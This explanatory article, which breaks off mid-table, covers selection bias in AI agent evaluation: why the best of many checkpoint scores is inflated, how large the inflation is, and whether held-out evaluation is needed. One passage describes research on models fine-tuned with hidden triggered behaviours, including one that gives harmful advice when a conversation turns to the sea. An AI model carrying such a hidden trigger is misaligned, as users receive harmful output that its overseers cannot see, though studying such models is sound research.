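# Separating Checkpoint Selection from Reported Results in Agent Evaluation

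## What checkpoint probes and held-out evaluations measure

An AI agent is a trained model, usually a language model, that works through a task in steps, such as running a command, calling a tool or moving a robot arm, and uses the result of each step to choose the next. Training an agent produces many versions of it. Developers test these versions along the way, keep one, often the best scorer, and publish a score for it. Choosing which version to keep is called checkpoint selection. The top-scoring version is probably good, but it was probably also a little lucky, so on average its winning score is higher than the score it would get on new tasks. This happens even when developers do nothing wrong, which makes it easy to miss.

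### One agent, from training to publication

Suppose a small company wants an agent that repairs faulty software. It collects 2,250 task instances. A task instance is one fully specified problem. Here it includes a description of the fault, the broken program, a random seed if the set-up needs one, and a grader, which is a set of automated tests that a correct repair passes. An attempt is one run of the agent on one instance (papers also call this a "trial", "episode" or "rollout"). The agent consists of a model and its harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and harness together.

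The engineers train on 2,000 of the instances, set aside 50 for comparing versions of the model, and hold back the remaining 200. During training, the software saves 20 copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. At each checkpoint, the engineers run the agent once on each of the 50 instances, called the selection set, and count the repairs that pass. This test run is a checkpoint probe, and its score helps the engineers decide which version to keep.

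Before training, the model repaired 22 of the 50. During training, it repaired 29 at checkpoint 9, 31 at checkpoint 14, 27 at checkpoint 17, and 28 at the last checkpoint. The engineers keep checkpoint 14, so the selection score is 31 out of 50, or 62%, which the company could publish immediately.

The engineers freeze their choice of checkpoint 14, which means they record it before seeing any results on the 200 test instances and don't change it afterwards. They then unlock those instances, which played no part in training or choosing the checkpoint, and run checkpoint 14 on them in what is called a held-out evaluation. It repairs 112 of them, or 56%. They also run the untrained starting version, which repairs 84.

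| | Selection set (50) | Held-out instances (200) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 44% | 42% | 2 points |
| Checkpoint 14 | 62% | 56% | 6 points (inflation) |
| Gain from training | 18 points | 14 points | 4 points (overstatement) |

The terms in the last column come from Hu and Tang (2026), *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. Inflation is a version's selection score minus its held-out score. Overstatement is the version's gain over the starting version in selection score minus its gain in held-out score. Overstatement is smaller than inflation here because the 50 instances happened to be slightly easy for the starting version too, so the starting version's own inflation is subtracted out.

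Engineers and customers need different percentages. The engineers had to decide which of 20 checkpoints to keep, so they needed only a ranking, which would be the same if every probe score were five points too high. The choice of checkpoint can matter, since Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, examined 75 completed training runs and found a median gap of 3.5 percentage points between a run's best and worst checkpoints, though some of any such gap is due to chance. A customer wants to know how often the agent will repair a fault that had no part in its development, so the 56% is the relevant figure. It may be off by a few points, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

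In *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse*, Jia (2026) repaired a compressed robot-control model and compared its checkpoints on a selection set of 36 trials. The best checkpoint succeeded in 24, and the full-size model it was meant to imitate succeeded in 19. Jia then fixed the choice and ran 36 held-out trials, in which that checkpoint succeeded in 18 and the full-size model in 17. The lead had shrunk from five trials to one, which Jia reads as parity. A neighbouring checkpoint succeeded in 21 held-out trials, but Jia declined to report that figure as the result because choosing that checkpoint would have meant using the held-out trials for selection.

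Other papers report the selection score and say so. *SOAR* (2026), which presents a robot control method, tests each training run every 200 epochs (passes through the training data) and averages the five highest scores. It states in its appendix that the same evaluations select the checkpoints, and it adds a separate test of the final checkpoint on other episodes. *WireCraft* (2026), a benchmark for handling cables in simulation, also selects checkpoints on the evaluation runs and calls its figures "an optimistic, best-observed estimate".

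### Training, validation and test sets

The company's 2,000, 50 and 200 instances follow a standard division in machine learning. Developers fit the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, on a training set, compare versions on a validation set (also called a development set), and measure the version they chose on a test set. For example, *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) compared six versions on a set named Dev-150, chose the one from iteration 100, and used another set, Final-945, only for the reported result.

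No weights are updated on the validation set, so a validation score is a fair estimate of performance on unseen tasks if the checkpoint was picked in advance. Had the engineers decided before training to keep checkpoint 14, its probe score would have been unbiased, with good and bad luck equally likely. But they picked it because it scored highest, and checkpoints that had good luck on those 50 instances were more likely to be picked, so winning scores are too high on average. The size of this bias depends on the number of checkpoints, the size of the selection set and how much the checkpoints really differ, and it can be negligible. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), a check over 200 random splits of the prompts found held-out rates within 0.003 of the published ones.

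A test set can also become a selection set. For example, this happens if the company dislikes the 56% score, tries checkpoint 9 on the same 200 instances and publishes whichever score is higher. Researchers often call data "held-out" when they only mean that the model did not train on it. Chang and colleagues use the word this way for their validation data, then measure the chosen checkpoints on a further, independent set, which a proper held-out evaluation requires.

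### The same choice without any training

A company can run into the same problems without changing the model's weights. Suppose it has a language model rewrite the harness instead, for example by adding an instruction or replacing a tool. After each rewrite, it scores the agent on the 50 instances and keeps the change if the score went up. The version it currently keeps as best is called the champion. Hu and Tang find this keep-if-better step across systems that edit prompts, memories, tools or whole programs, and they treat it as selection under measurement noise, which is also how checkpoint 14 was chosen.

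All 20 checkpoints in the company's training run would have existed whichever one the engineers kept, but in a loop each new proposal starts from the champion, so a proposal that wins by luck also affects later proposals.

*Scale and Selection* (2026), a study of robot agents that work through a visual interface, used a strict form of the rule, in which a challenger replaces the champion only if it scores higher on the same cases. In a 30-round campaign on five training tasks, one challenger replaced the champion, and the training score rose from 20% to 40%, the equivalent of one more success. On 100 attempts at other tasks, the new champion scored 47% and the original harness 51%. A four-point difference on 100 attempts is well within chance, so the edit may have been harmless, but there is no held-out evidence that it helped.

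The pseudocode in *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) runs the agent on one task per iteration, keeps the best-scoring harness, and at the end returns that harness, its best score and a log of the iterations. A training score like this can easily end up in a write-up because the loop already returns it as part of selection, while a held-out score takes extra work.

### Selection bias, contamination and faulty graders

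Published scores go wrong for other reasons as well, and two of them are easy to confuse with selection bias.

Benchmark scores can be distorted by contamination, where the model has trained on the test items or their solutions, and by faulty graders, which reject correct work or pass bad work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents both problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks from public code repositories. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix, or details of the problem statement word for word, for at least some of the tasks. OpenAI also had engineers review 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious defects in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function by a name that the problem description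 never mentions. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% after a researcher fixed the grading and task descriptions and made the harness less restrictive. The old grader had marked down "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…".

Selection bias would remain even if the company wrote all its instances by hand, kept them off the internet and gave them perfect tests, because luck would still slightly inflate the highest of 20 probe scores.

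A held-out evaluation deals with selection bias but not the other two problems. If the company's tests reject a tenth of all correct repairs, both the score on the 50 instances and the score on the 200 will be too low, and the inflation between them will look ordinary. The inflation will also look ordinary if a leak covers both sets. A leak that covers only the selection set is harder to handle because it widens the gap in the same direction as luck does. Jia's case partly fits this description. The training data for the repair came from recordings of the same scene layouts that made up the selection set, and Jia notes that the high selection score is consistent with specialization to those scenes. The drop from 24 to 18 is inflation by definition, but it is impossible to say how much of it was luck.

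### Where the luck comes from

A checkpoint's score depends partly on which instances the developers happened to draw. A different set of 50 software faults would have been a little easier or harder, and would have suited some checkpoints better than others. For an agent that repairs 56% of all such faults, the score on 50 random instances has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about 7 percentage points, compared with about 3.5 on 200 instances.

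Attempts also vary on identical instances. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, sampling setting and harness ten times each on the same 500 software tasks. Each combination's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to 0, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable, did not remove the variation, because the software that serves the model introduces small numerical differences, and changing one word early on can change what the agent does next. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists plugin errors, along with the model's random sampling, as causes of variation between attempts.

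Results also depend on the training seed, the random number that fixes one run of a training method. A new seed gives a new run with different checkpoints, some better and some worse. Error bars often leave out this variation. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), a paper on agents that work in a computer terminal, used five attempts per task and repeated the whole evaluation three times. It states that the resulting spread describes one fixed checkpoint, so the spread does not indicate what a second training run would produce. *RLiD* (2026), whose agents play the puzzle game Sokoban, separates variation between attempts from variation between training runs by averaging repeated attempts within each training seed before averaging over seeds. The training seed matters to a rival judging the company's training method, but a customer who will use checkpoint 14 can ignore it.

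It helps to check whether a sample size counts different task instances or repeated attempts at the same ones. Jia's 36 held-out trials use 12 scene layouts with three random seeds each, and the seed affects only how the model samples its actions. The trials therefore cover 12 task instances with three attempts at each, rather than 36 separate problems.

### What to publish

Practice is unsettled, and often invisible. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) remarks that most papers in its branch of reinforcement learning, where a program checks the model's answers, leave their selection protocol unspecified. At the large laboratories, according to Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, benchmark numbers decide which checkpoint ships, and nobody discloses which public benchmarks the developers held out and which they tuned against. On what the company in the example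 ought to publish, there are four views:

- It should publish the selection score and say that this score also made the choice, because the bias is often small and rival methods chosen in the same way share it.
- It should publish the score of the final checkpoint, whatever that turns out to be, because a version fixed in advance has not won anything by luck.
- It should publish a held-out evaluation of the checkpoint it kept, because only instances with no part in the choice give an unbiased estimate for new tasks.
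- It should publish a score from the instances it already has, with a statistical correction for the selection, because good new instances are expensive and sometimes there are none to be had.

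## Why the best score among many checkpoints is too high

In a simple example, two checkpoints each repair 60% of all software faults, and a short probe scores each of them either five points too high or five points too low, with equal chance. In one of the four equally likely outcomes, both checkpoints score 55%. In the other three, at least one scores 65%. Each checkpoint's score is right on average, but the higher of the two scores averages 62.5%. A developer who always publishes the higher score will therefore overstate the repair rate by 2.5 points on average.

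### The general argument

The same thing happens with any number of checkpoints and almost any kind of error. The winner is the checkpoint with the highest probe score, and the best checkpoint is the one with the highest true success rate. They may be the same checkpoint, but the developer can't tell. The argument assumes that every probe score is unbiased, meaning that its average over many probes would equal the checkpoint's true success rate. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), which walks through the standard proof, gets the result from two comparisons.

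1. The winner's score is at least as high as the best checkpoint's score, because the winner has the top score.
2. The best checkpoint's score is, on average, equal to its true rate, and that rate is at least as high as the winner's true rate.

Writing V for a score, μ for a true rate and E for an average over many repetitions, this gives

E[V of the winner] ≥ μ of the best ≥ E[μ of the winner].

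The winning score is too high on average, even as an estimate of the best checkpoint's true rate, and the winner may not be the best checkpoint. Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves that the average winning score equals the best checkpoint's true rate only if that checkpoint gets the top score every time. Otherwise, the best checkpoint sometimes has an unlucky low score, and a rival's higher score replaces it. No lower score ever replaces a lucky high one, so the errors no longer cancel.

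Smith and Winkler (2006) gave the effect its usual name in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote for decision analysts, who estimate the value of several investments and recommend the one with the highest estimate. They showed that the chosen investment is worth less than its estimate on average, even when every estimate is unbiased. The actual value minus the estimate is called "postdecision surprise", a term that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* traces to a 1984 paper by Harrison and March.

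The related term "winner's curse" comes from auctions. Thaler (1988) credits it to petroleum engineers Capen, Clapp and Campbell, who wrote in 1971 about companies bidding for drilling rights. The oil under a tract is worth about the same to every bidder, but each relies on its own experts' estimate of that value. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest bidder has probably overestimated. Mathematically, twenty companies' estimates of one tract are like the scores of twenty equally good checkpoints on a noisy test.

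Gelman (2026), in a blog post titled *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that under either curse, choosing the top scorer can be a sound decision even though its estimated score is too optimistic. He also describes a case from a 2007 paper he wrote with Rogard and Lu, in which an analyst chooses between two options in each of many situations and then averages the chosen options' estimates. Averaging doesn't remove the bias, because every estimate is biased in the same direction. The same problem arises when a developer picks a different checkpoint for each of ten benchmarks and publishes the mean of the ten winning scores.

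People don't seem to correct for the effect on their own. In four studies reported in *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, students and managers were too optimistic about the options they chose, and they behaved as if they were unaware that overestimating an option makes them more likely to choose it.

### Equally good checkpoints

The size of the bias is easiest to work out when the checkpoints are all equally good. Suppose there are K of them, and the developer tests each on its own random set of instances, so that their errors are independent. Suppose also that the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation e. The winner's score is then too high by an average of

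inflation = κ(K) × e,

where κ(K) is the average value of the highest of K independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

If the true success rate is p, the standard error e of the rate measured on n instances is √(p(1−p)/n). With a true rate of 50% and 50 instances, e is √(0.25/50), or about 7 percentage points.

| Checkpoints (K) | κ(K) | Average inflation with 50 instances |
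|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 13 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18 points |

If the software company from the background example had trained 20 checkpoints that each repaired exactly half of all faults, the best probe score would have been about 63% on average. The company's actual best score was 62%. From that score alone, the engineers could not have ruled out that every checkpoint repaired only half of all faults.

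The inflation grows slowly with the number of checkpoints. Going from 20 to 100 adds less than five points. The inflation shrinks faster as the number of instances grows, since quadrupling the instances halves e and therefore the inflation. The common approximation of κ(K) as √(2 ln K) is accurate only for very large K. For 20 checkpoints it gives 2.45, about 30% too high.

The bias exists even if the errors aren't normally distributed, although its size depends on the shape of their distribution. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) gives an upper limit on the bias that uses only the variances of the scores. For 20 checkpoints with an e of 7 points, the limit is about 31 points, which is too loose to be much use as an estimate.

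Averaging several top scores, as *SOAR* does, reduces the inflation without removing it. If a run had 20 equally good checkpoints with independent errors, the average of the top five would still be too high by about 1.21e, compared with 1.87e for the top score alone.

### How much of the winner's lead is real

Checkpoints usually differ in skill, in which case part of the winner's lead is real. Let the true success rates have standard deviation s. A checkpoint can score above average because it is better, because it was lucky, or both. Skill and luck are independent, so their variances add, and the scores have standard deviation √(s² + e²). The winner's measured lead over the average checkpoint is therefore κ(K) × √(s² + e²) on average.

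The share of that lead which is real is called the reliability:

h² = s² / (s² + e²).

h² is the slope of the line that best predicts true leads from measured leads. That slope equals the covariance of the two quantities divided by the variance of the measured one. Luck is unrelated to skill, so the covariance is s². If skill and luck are both normally distributed, a checkpoint that measures 10 points above the mean has a true lead of 10 × h² points on average. Hu and Tang, whose model applies these formulas to self-improvement loops, note that animal breeders have long used the same equation to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage will appear in its offspring.

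Suppose the company's 20 checkpoints have true rates that average about 50%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The table shows the average result of choosing the top scorer, rounded.

| Instances per checkpoint | e | Reliability h² | Winner's measured lead | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 15% | 14.3 points | 2.2 points | 12.2 points |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 42% | 8.7 points | 3.6 points | 5.0 points |
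| 500 | 2.2 points | 64% | 7.0 points | 4.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 100% | 5.6 points | 5.6 points | 0 |

With 50 instances, the winning checkpoint appears to be about 14 points better than the average checkpoint but is really about 2 points better. With 500 instances, the apparent lead is half as large, but the real lead rises to about 4.5 points, out of the 5.6 that a perfect test would give. A larger selection set therefore makes the published score more accurate and gets the company a better agent. It also lowers the winning score, which can look like a worse result to anyone who doesn't know why.

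Adding checkpoints is a poorer use of the same testing budget. Testing 20 checkpoints on 500 instances each takes 10,000 attempts. If those attempts were spent on 200 checkpoints with 50 instances each, the top-scoring checkpoint would have a real lead of about 3.2 points, and luck would add nearly 18 points to its score.

A spread of 3 points may be too large. With that spread, the best and worst of twenty checkpoints would differ by about 11 points, but Chang and colleagues found a median gap of 3.5 points. If s is only 1 point, the reliability with 50 instances falls to 2%, and the winner is really better than the average checkpoint by about a quarter of a point. The choice of checkpoint then hardly matters, but the winning score is still about 13 points too high.

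The formula can also mislead when a few checkpoints have collapsed. They increase s, which makes the scores look more reliable, but they don't make it easier to tell the top checkpoints apart. Hu and Tang found that the normal model overstated reliability in their data for this kind of reason. Very weak checkpoints also have no realistic chance of getting the top score, so if ten of the 20 are very weak, the relevant κ is closer to 1.54, the value for ten.

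Smith and Winkler simulated choosing among three options with fixed differences in true value, where the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. A fault in their simulation made the figures they first published too small, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them. When the three options are equally good, the chosen option's true value is on average 0.85 below its estimate. When the true values are 1 apart, the average shortfall is 0.54, which the original paper reported as 0.22. When they are 2 apart, the best option is chosen 92% of the time, but the average shortfall is still 0.21. For the company, with an e of 7 points, that last case would mean true rates 14 points apart and a published score about 1.5 points too high on average, even though the choice of checkpoint would usually be right.

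Reliability also matters when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one checkpoint scores 60% on 50 instances and another scores 54% on 500. If the average checkpoint repairs 50% and s is 3 points, the best guess is 50 + 0.15 × 10, or 51.5%, for the first and 50 + 0.64 × 4, or 52.6%, for the second. The company should therefore keep the second checkpoint, even though it scored lower. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of adjustment as a remedy for the curse, because it lowers high estimates more when they are more uncertain. It requires knowing roughly how much the true rates vary, and a developer who assumes too large an s will not lower the winner's estimate enough.

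### A biased score can pick a good checkpoint

Choosing a checkpoint requires only a ranking, and random noise does more damage to a ranking than a constant bias does.

Suppose the company has 500 practice faults that are a little too easy, so every checkpoint scores five points too high on them, and 50 realistic faults with no such bias. If s is 3 points, choosing a checkpoint with the practice faults gives a real lead of about 4.5 points, and choosing with the realistic ones gives about 2. The company should therefore choose with the practice faults but not publish the resulting score. This works only if the bias is about the same for every checkpoint. If some checkpoints have learned tricks that work only on easy faults, the bias also changes how the checkpoints rank, and adding more easy faults won't fix that.

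Cawley and Talbot (2010) brought this point to machine learning in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They studied classifiers, which sort examples into two classes, and the settings a developer chooses before training one. Researchers had often praised selection scores for being unbiased. Cawley and Talbot argued that low variance matters at least as much, because a developer sees only one noisy version of the score and picks the setting that looks best on it.

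In one experiment, they trained classifiers on 256 artificial examples and chose the settings 100 times, each time with a different random validation set. With 64 examples in each validation set, the chosen settings varied widely, and some produced classifiers that were much too simple or much too complicated. With 256 examples, the settings clustered more tightly around the best ones, and fewer gave bad results. The validation error of the chosen settings was strongly biased, and they wrote that developers should not use it to estimate performance.

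They also showed that searching too long can make the choice itself worse. They generated 1,000 small data sets and, on each, adjusted the settings step by step to reduce the validation error. The validation error kept falling throughout, but the true error began to rise after about 30 to 40 steps, because the search was now fitting noise in the particular data set. This can happen in a search that uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, such as a loop that rewrites an agent's harness, but not in the simple model with a fixed pool of checkpoints, where testing more of them never lowers the winner's expected quality.

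Having more settings to adjust made the problem worse. On 13 standard data sets, Cawley and Talbot compared a classifier with only two settings to a version with a separate setting for every input. The flexible version could match the simple one exactly, so with perfect selection it could never do worse. It got better selection scores on most of the data sets but a significantly lower test error on only one. On a heart disease data set, it had the better selection score but a test error of 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version.

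### When every checkpoint faces the same instances

In the calculations so far, each checkpoint had its own random instances. In practice, developers nearly always run all the checkpoints on the same selection set, as the company did with its 50 faults. If those faults happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, and this shared error doesn't affect which checkpoint wins.

The error in each score has a part shared by all the checkpoints and a part individual to each. Only the individual part affects which checkpoint is chosen, so the formulas for inflation and reliability should use only its standard deviation. Its size depends on how often the checkpoints disagree. Suppose any two of the company's checkpoints get different results on one fault in eight, and agree on the rest because some faults are easy for all of them and others are too hard. The variance of the individual error is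 then half of 1/8, divided by 50, so its standard deviation is 3.5 points instead of 7.

That equals the error with 200 separate instances per checkpoint, so the second row of the table applies. If s is 3 points, the reliability is 42% and the expected inflation is about 5 points. The company's actual inflation was 6 points. Comparing checkpoints on the same instances is therefore much better for choosing between them and also reduces the bias.

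The published score still contains the shared error, which has a standard deviation of about 6 points in this example. This error is as likely to lower the score as to raise it, so it adds nothing to the average inflation, but it can make any single published score badly wrong. Subtracting the starting version's score on the same instances removes much of the shared error. It doesn't remove the inflation from picking the highest-scoring checkpoint, because the starting version wasn't picked for its score.

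### Keeping only changes that beat the current version

A loop that tests one change at a time and keeps it if the score improves also selects for luck, even though it doesn't choose among 20 candidates at once. *Inevitable disappointment and decision making based on forecasts* describes the same effect in business, where a manager considers a single project and accepts it if its forecast passes a threshold. Even if forecasts are unbiased across all projects, the forecasts for accepted projects are too high on average.

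Suppose a change makes the agent worse by e, where e is now the standard deviation of the error in the measured difference between the two versions. The change will look like an improvement only if luck adds more than e to its result, which happens about 16% of the time. In those cases luck adds 1.53e on average, as Hu and Tang calculate from the normal distribution, so the loop's log shows an average gain of 0.53e for a change that made the agent worse.

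| True effect of the change | Chance that the loop keeps it | Average measured gain if kept | Average overstatement if kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| −e | 16% | 0.53e | 1.53e |
| 0 | 50% | 0.80e | 0.80e |
| +e | 84% | 1.29e | 0.29e |

The worst changes are overstated the most, because they need the most luck to be kept. How misleading the log is therefore depends on the mix of changes the loop proposes. Suppose 80 of 100 proposals have a true effect of −e and the other 20 have +e, and the loop tests each against the same current version. It would keep about 13 harmful changes and 17 helpful ones. The kept changes would show an average gain of 0.96e, but their true average gain would be 0.14e. If e is 5 points, the reported gain is nearly 5 points per change, while the real gain is less than 1.

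Many loops combine both kinds of selection by generating several candidates, taking the one with the highest score, and keeping it only if it also beats the current version. Luck already raises the winner's score on average, and the second step increases this bias by removing winners that weren't lucky enough to pass. A stricter threshold would let through fewer harmful changes, but it would also reject more helpful ones, and luck would still account for some of the scores of the changes it kept.

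### Different methods get different amounts of bias

Judging by the formulas, the bias can distort comparisons between methods even when everyone chooses their checkpoints in the same way. A method gains more from luck if its checkpoints are nearly equal in skill but erratic in their results, or if it produces more of them.

Cawley and Talbot tested this by comparing three kinds of classifier on the 13 data sets. They first chose the settings afresh for each split of the data, so that the test examples had no influence on the choice, and the three classifiers were nearly tied. They then tried a popular shortcut, which is to choose settings on the first five splits and use the median of each setting for all the splits. When they applied the shortcut to only one classifier, it scored significantly better than the other two. They called this advantage "entirely spurious". It came partly from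 test examples that had helped to choose the settings and partly from the median being steadier than any single choice.

Even when two of the classifiers both used the shortcut, it favoured one of them by a statistically significant amount on five of the 13 data sets. In a further experiment, Cawley and Talbot deliberately made the selection step noisier. Evaluation without the shortcut showed that the resulting classifiers were poor. The shortcut hid this, so it helped the least reliable selection method the most.

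They also measured the effect of a simpler mistake, choosing the settings once using all the data and then estimating the error on parts of the same data. This underestimated the error on all 13 data sets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points, even though there were only two settings to choose. These biases are small compared with the 13 points in the company's worst case, but on the breast cancer data, where the bias was 1.19 points, the unbiased error estimates for the three classifiers were only about 0.2 points apart.

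## The case for reporting the score that chose the checkpoint

A developer who reports the score that chose the checkpoint accepts some bias, but can use every available task for selection. The result is also easy to compare with those of rival methods whose developers report their best checkpoint's score. This can be a reasonable trade if the bias is small or raises every method's score by the same amount.

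### When tasks are scarce

Testing agents is expensive. *EarlyEval* (2026), a paper on stopping test runs early, puts the cost of one pass through SWE-bench Verified at several hundred dollars. A pass through SWE-bench Multimodal, where runs take longer, costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median of about $800 in fees to run one agent on eight benchmarks. At that price, a developer who tests 20 checkpoints on all eight will spend about $16,000.

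Good tasks can also be scarce. The 2026 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition that many researchers use as a benchmark, has only 30 problems, so a developer who sets half of them aside has 15 left for choosing checkpoints. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, reports that a 36-item test has a margin of error of about 16 points either way, which is enough to put checkpoints in the wrong order. It describes a peak score of 66.7% that fell to 55.6% in another round of evaluation. It recommends choosing checkpoints on 500 samples, which reduces the margin to 4.4 points. A team that has 500 tasks and reserves 400 for a final test can use only 100 to choose checkpoints, which raises the margin to about 10 points.

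The software company chose a checkpoint on 50 of its 250 non-training instances and tested the winner on the other 200. It could instead have chosen on all 250 and published the winning score. To show what the company could have gained, the table compares the two plans, assuming, as before, that the checkpoints' true success rates have a standard deviation of 3 points and that any two checkpoints get different results on one fault in eight.

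| | Choose on 50, test on 200 | Choose on 250, publish that score |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's real lead over the average checkpoint | 3.6 points | 5.0 points |
| Average bias of the published score | 0 | 1.4 points |
| Typical error of the published score, bias included | 3.5 points | 3.4 points |
| Attempts needed | 1,200 | 5,000 |

The company gets a better agent by using all 250 instances to choose the checkpoint, and the published score is typically about as close to the truth as the held-out one, because the larger sample makes up for the bias. This is a strong argument for the practice, but it depends on how much the checkpoints' true rates differ. If the standard deviation is only 1 point, the company gains about half a point of real performance and the bias rises to 2.5 points. Chang and colleagues found that more validation data improved the choice of checkpoint, but their test on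 split data showed that reusing the selection items can overstate the gain.

The last row of the table also weakens the cost argument. Choosing on 250 instances takes four times as many attempts, because all 20 checkpoints must be run on every selection instance, while only the selected checkpoint must be run on the held-out ones. A company that is short of money rather than tasks should therefore keep its selection set small and still pay for a held-out evaluation.

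### When the bias is small

If a developer compares three equally good checkpoints on the same 500 tasks, and any two get different results on one task in eight, the highest score is too high by slightly less than 1 point on average. With 20 checkpoints and 50 tasks, it is too high by nearly 7 points.

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, the researchers checked whether their own bias was negligible. They trained adapters, small add-ons that make a language model describe hidden behaviour it learned in fine-tuning, such as answering in French whenever a secret marker appears in the prompt. They saved eight versions of each adapter and asked each version questions from a fixed set of 100. The published score is the share of all 100 questions on which at least one of five answers described the behaviour correctly.

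Because those questions had also guided the choice of version, the researchers split them randomly into two halves of 50, chose a version on one half and scored it on the other. They did this 200 times. For every behaviour, the held-out rate was within 0.003 of the published one. In six of seven cases, the version chosen most often was the one the researchers had published. The exception was a model that gives harmful advice when a conversation turns to the sea, for which 156 of the 200 splits led to a different version. The researchers kept the published version because it described the behaviour in more general terms. The two versions scored within a percentage point of each other on the full set.

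This is good evidence that selection had little effect on the published rates. It was also an easy case, because the 100 questions are all paraphrases of whether the model has any unusual habits. A version that does well on 50 will usually do well on the other 50. Software faults differ from one another far more, so a checkpoint's score on one half is a weaker predictor of its score on the other.

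*Winning by Peeking* (2026) reports a similarly small bias outside agent research, in AutoML, software that automatically searches for a good model for a given data set. The paper compares the best test score among all the candidates with the test score of the candidate that a separate validation set would have picked. At the largest search budget, the difference was 0.27 percentage points of accuracy, compared with a theoretical upper bound of 1.30 based on the approximation √(2 ln K). The bound was too high largely because every candidate was tested on the same examples and so shared much of the error. The bound is also measured relative to an average candidate, while the 0.27 points are relative to one that was already well chosen.

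### Whether the bias cancels between methods

Many published results are comparisons, and a comparison can still be right when a large bias affects both scores equally. Suppose two teams each test 20 checkpoints on the same tasks and publish their best scores. If luck adds seven points to each score on average, the difference between them is still right on average, so the bias doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to know which training method is better.

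*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* checks this argument directly. The researchers trained language models by branching partway through a solution and comparing how the branches turned out. They compared two new ways of choosing the branching point with two baselines, on three models and two subjects, mathematics and programming, which made 24 combinations. They tested the model every 20 training steps and reported the results of the checkpoint with the best average score. They then recomputed all the results under two other rules. One takes the best checkpoint for each benchmark separately, so a single row of results can come from three different checkpoints. The other takes the checkpoint at the same fixed step for every method in a group.

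Compared with the fixed step, picking the best checkpoint for each benchmark added 1.98 points to the baselines and 1.71 points to the new methods. It also scored 0.52 points higher than the published rule on average, so the published rule must have added about 1.3 points over the fixed step. Some of these gains may come from checkpoints that really were better than the one at the fixed step, rather than from luck. But choosing the checkpoint helped both groups almost equally, and the baselines slightly more, so it can't explain why the new methods won. One of the new methods had the best mathematics average on all three models under all three rules.

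Small leads held up less well at the fixed step. On the mathematics benchmarks with OLMo-3-7B, one new method led the other by 1.1 points in the published results, but at the fixed step both scored 21.2%. In programming with Qwen3-4B, a new method led by 0.4 points in the published results, but a baseline led at the fixed step.

Some of the runs also had different lengths. In programming with OLMo-3-7B, the winning method's published checkpoint came from step 520, while one rival's run had stopped at step 440. When the researchers cut all four methods off at step 440, the winner's lead over the runner-up fell from 3.4 points to 1.6. Part of the lost lead may have been a real benefit of longer training, but the methods had not all been trained for the same number of steps.

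### What cancelling requires

The bias cancels only if the methods have about the same number of checkpoints and about the same amount of noise. Suppose two methods produce equally good checkpoints and each probe score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points, but one team saves 31 checkpoints and the other saves 10. By the formula κ(K) × e, the winning scores are too high by 2.06 × 5 = 10.3 points and 1.54 × 5 = 7.7 points, respectively. The method with 31 checkpoints will appear about 2.6 points better on average, from selection alone.

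An imbalance like this can arise even if both teams save the same number of checkpoints per run. With 10 checkpoints per run, a team that tries three learning rates for its own method and only the default for a rival's has 30 candidates for its own method and 10 for the rival's. If two methods get equal computing time, the faster one can also test more candidates, which gives it more chances of a lucky score. *Winning by Peeking* found that the bias grew with the computing budget, because a larger budget allows more candidates.

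Unequal noise can matter as much. If both teams save 20 checkpoints, but the errors have a standard deviation of 5 points for one method and 3 for the other, the noisier method gains an extra 3.7 points. The noise can differ even on identical tasks, because one method's checkpoints may solve nearly the same tasks from one probe to the next, while another's gain some and lose others.

The inflation from selecting a checkpoint doesn't cancel when only one side of the comparison was selected. The untrained starting version has a single score, and so does an existing model used as a reference, such as the full-size model in Jia's robot study. Even when the inflation does cancel in the comparison, it remains in the scores themselves, so two methods can be ranked correctly while both scores are ten points too high.

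### Brain recordings: equal searches, unequal gains

Research outside the agent field shows that searching the same number of checkpoints doesn't ensure equal bias. In *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, Suo, Wang and Li (2026) trained networks to recognize emotions from electrical recordings of people's brains (EEG) as they watched film clips. They saved 80 checkpoints in each training run and divided the test clips into two pools. They chose a checkpoint on one pool, scored it on the other, then swapped the pools and averaged the results. The table shows the effect of increasing the number of candidate checkpoints from five to 80. SEED, SEED-IV and SEED-V are data sets of such recordings, with 15 or 16 participants each.

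| Training and test clips | Network | Change on the clips that chose | Change on the other clips |
|---|---|---|---|
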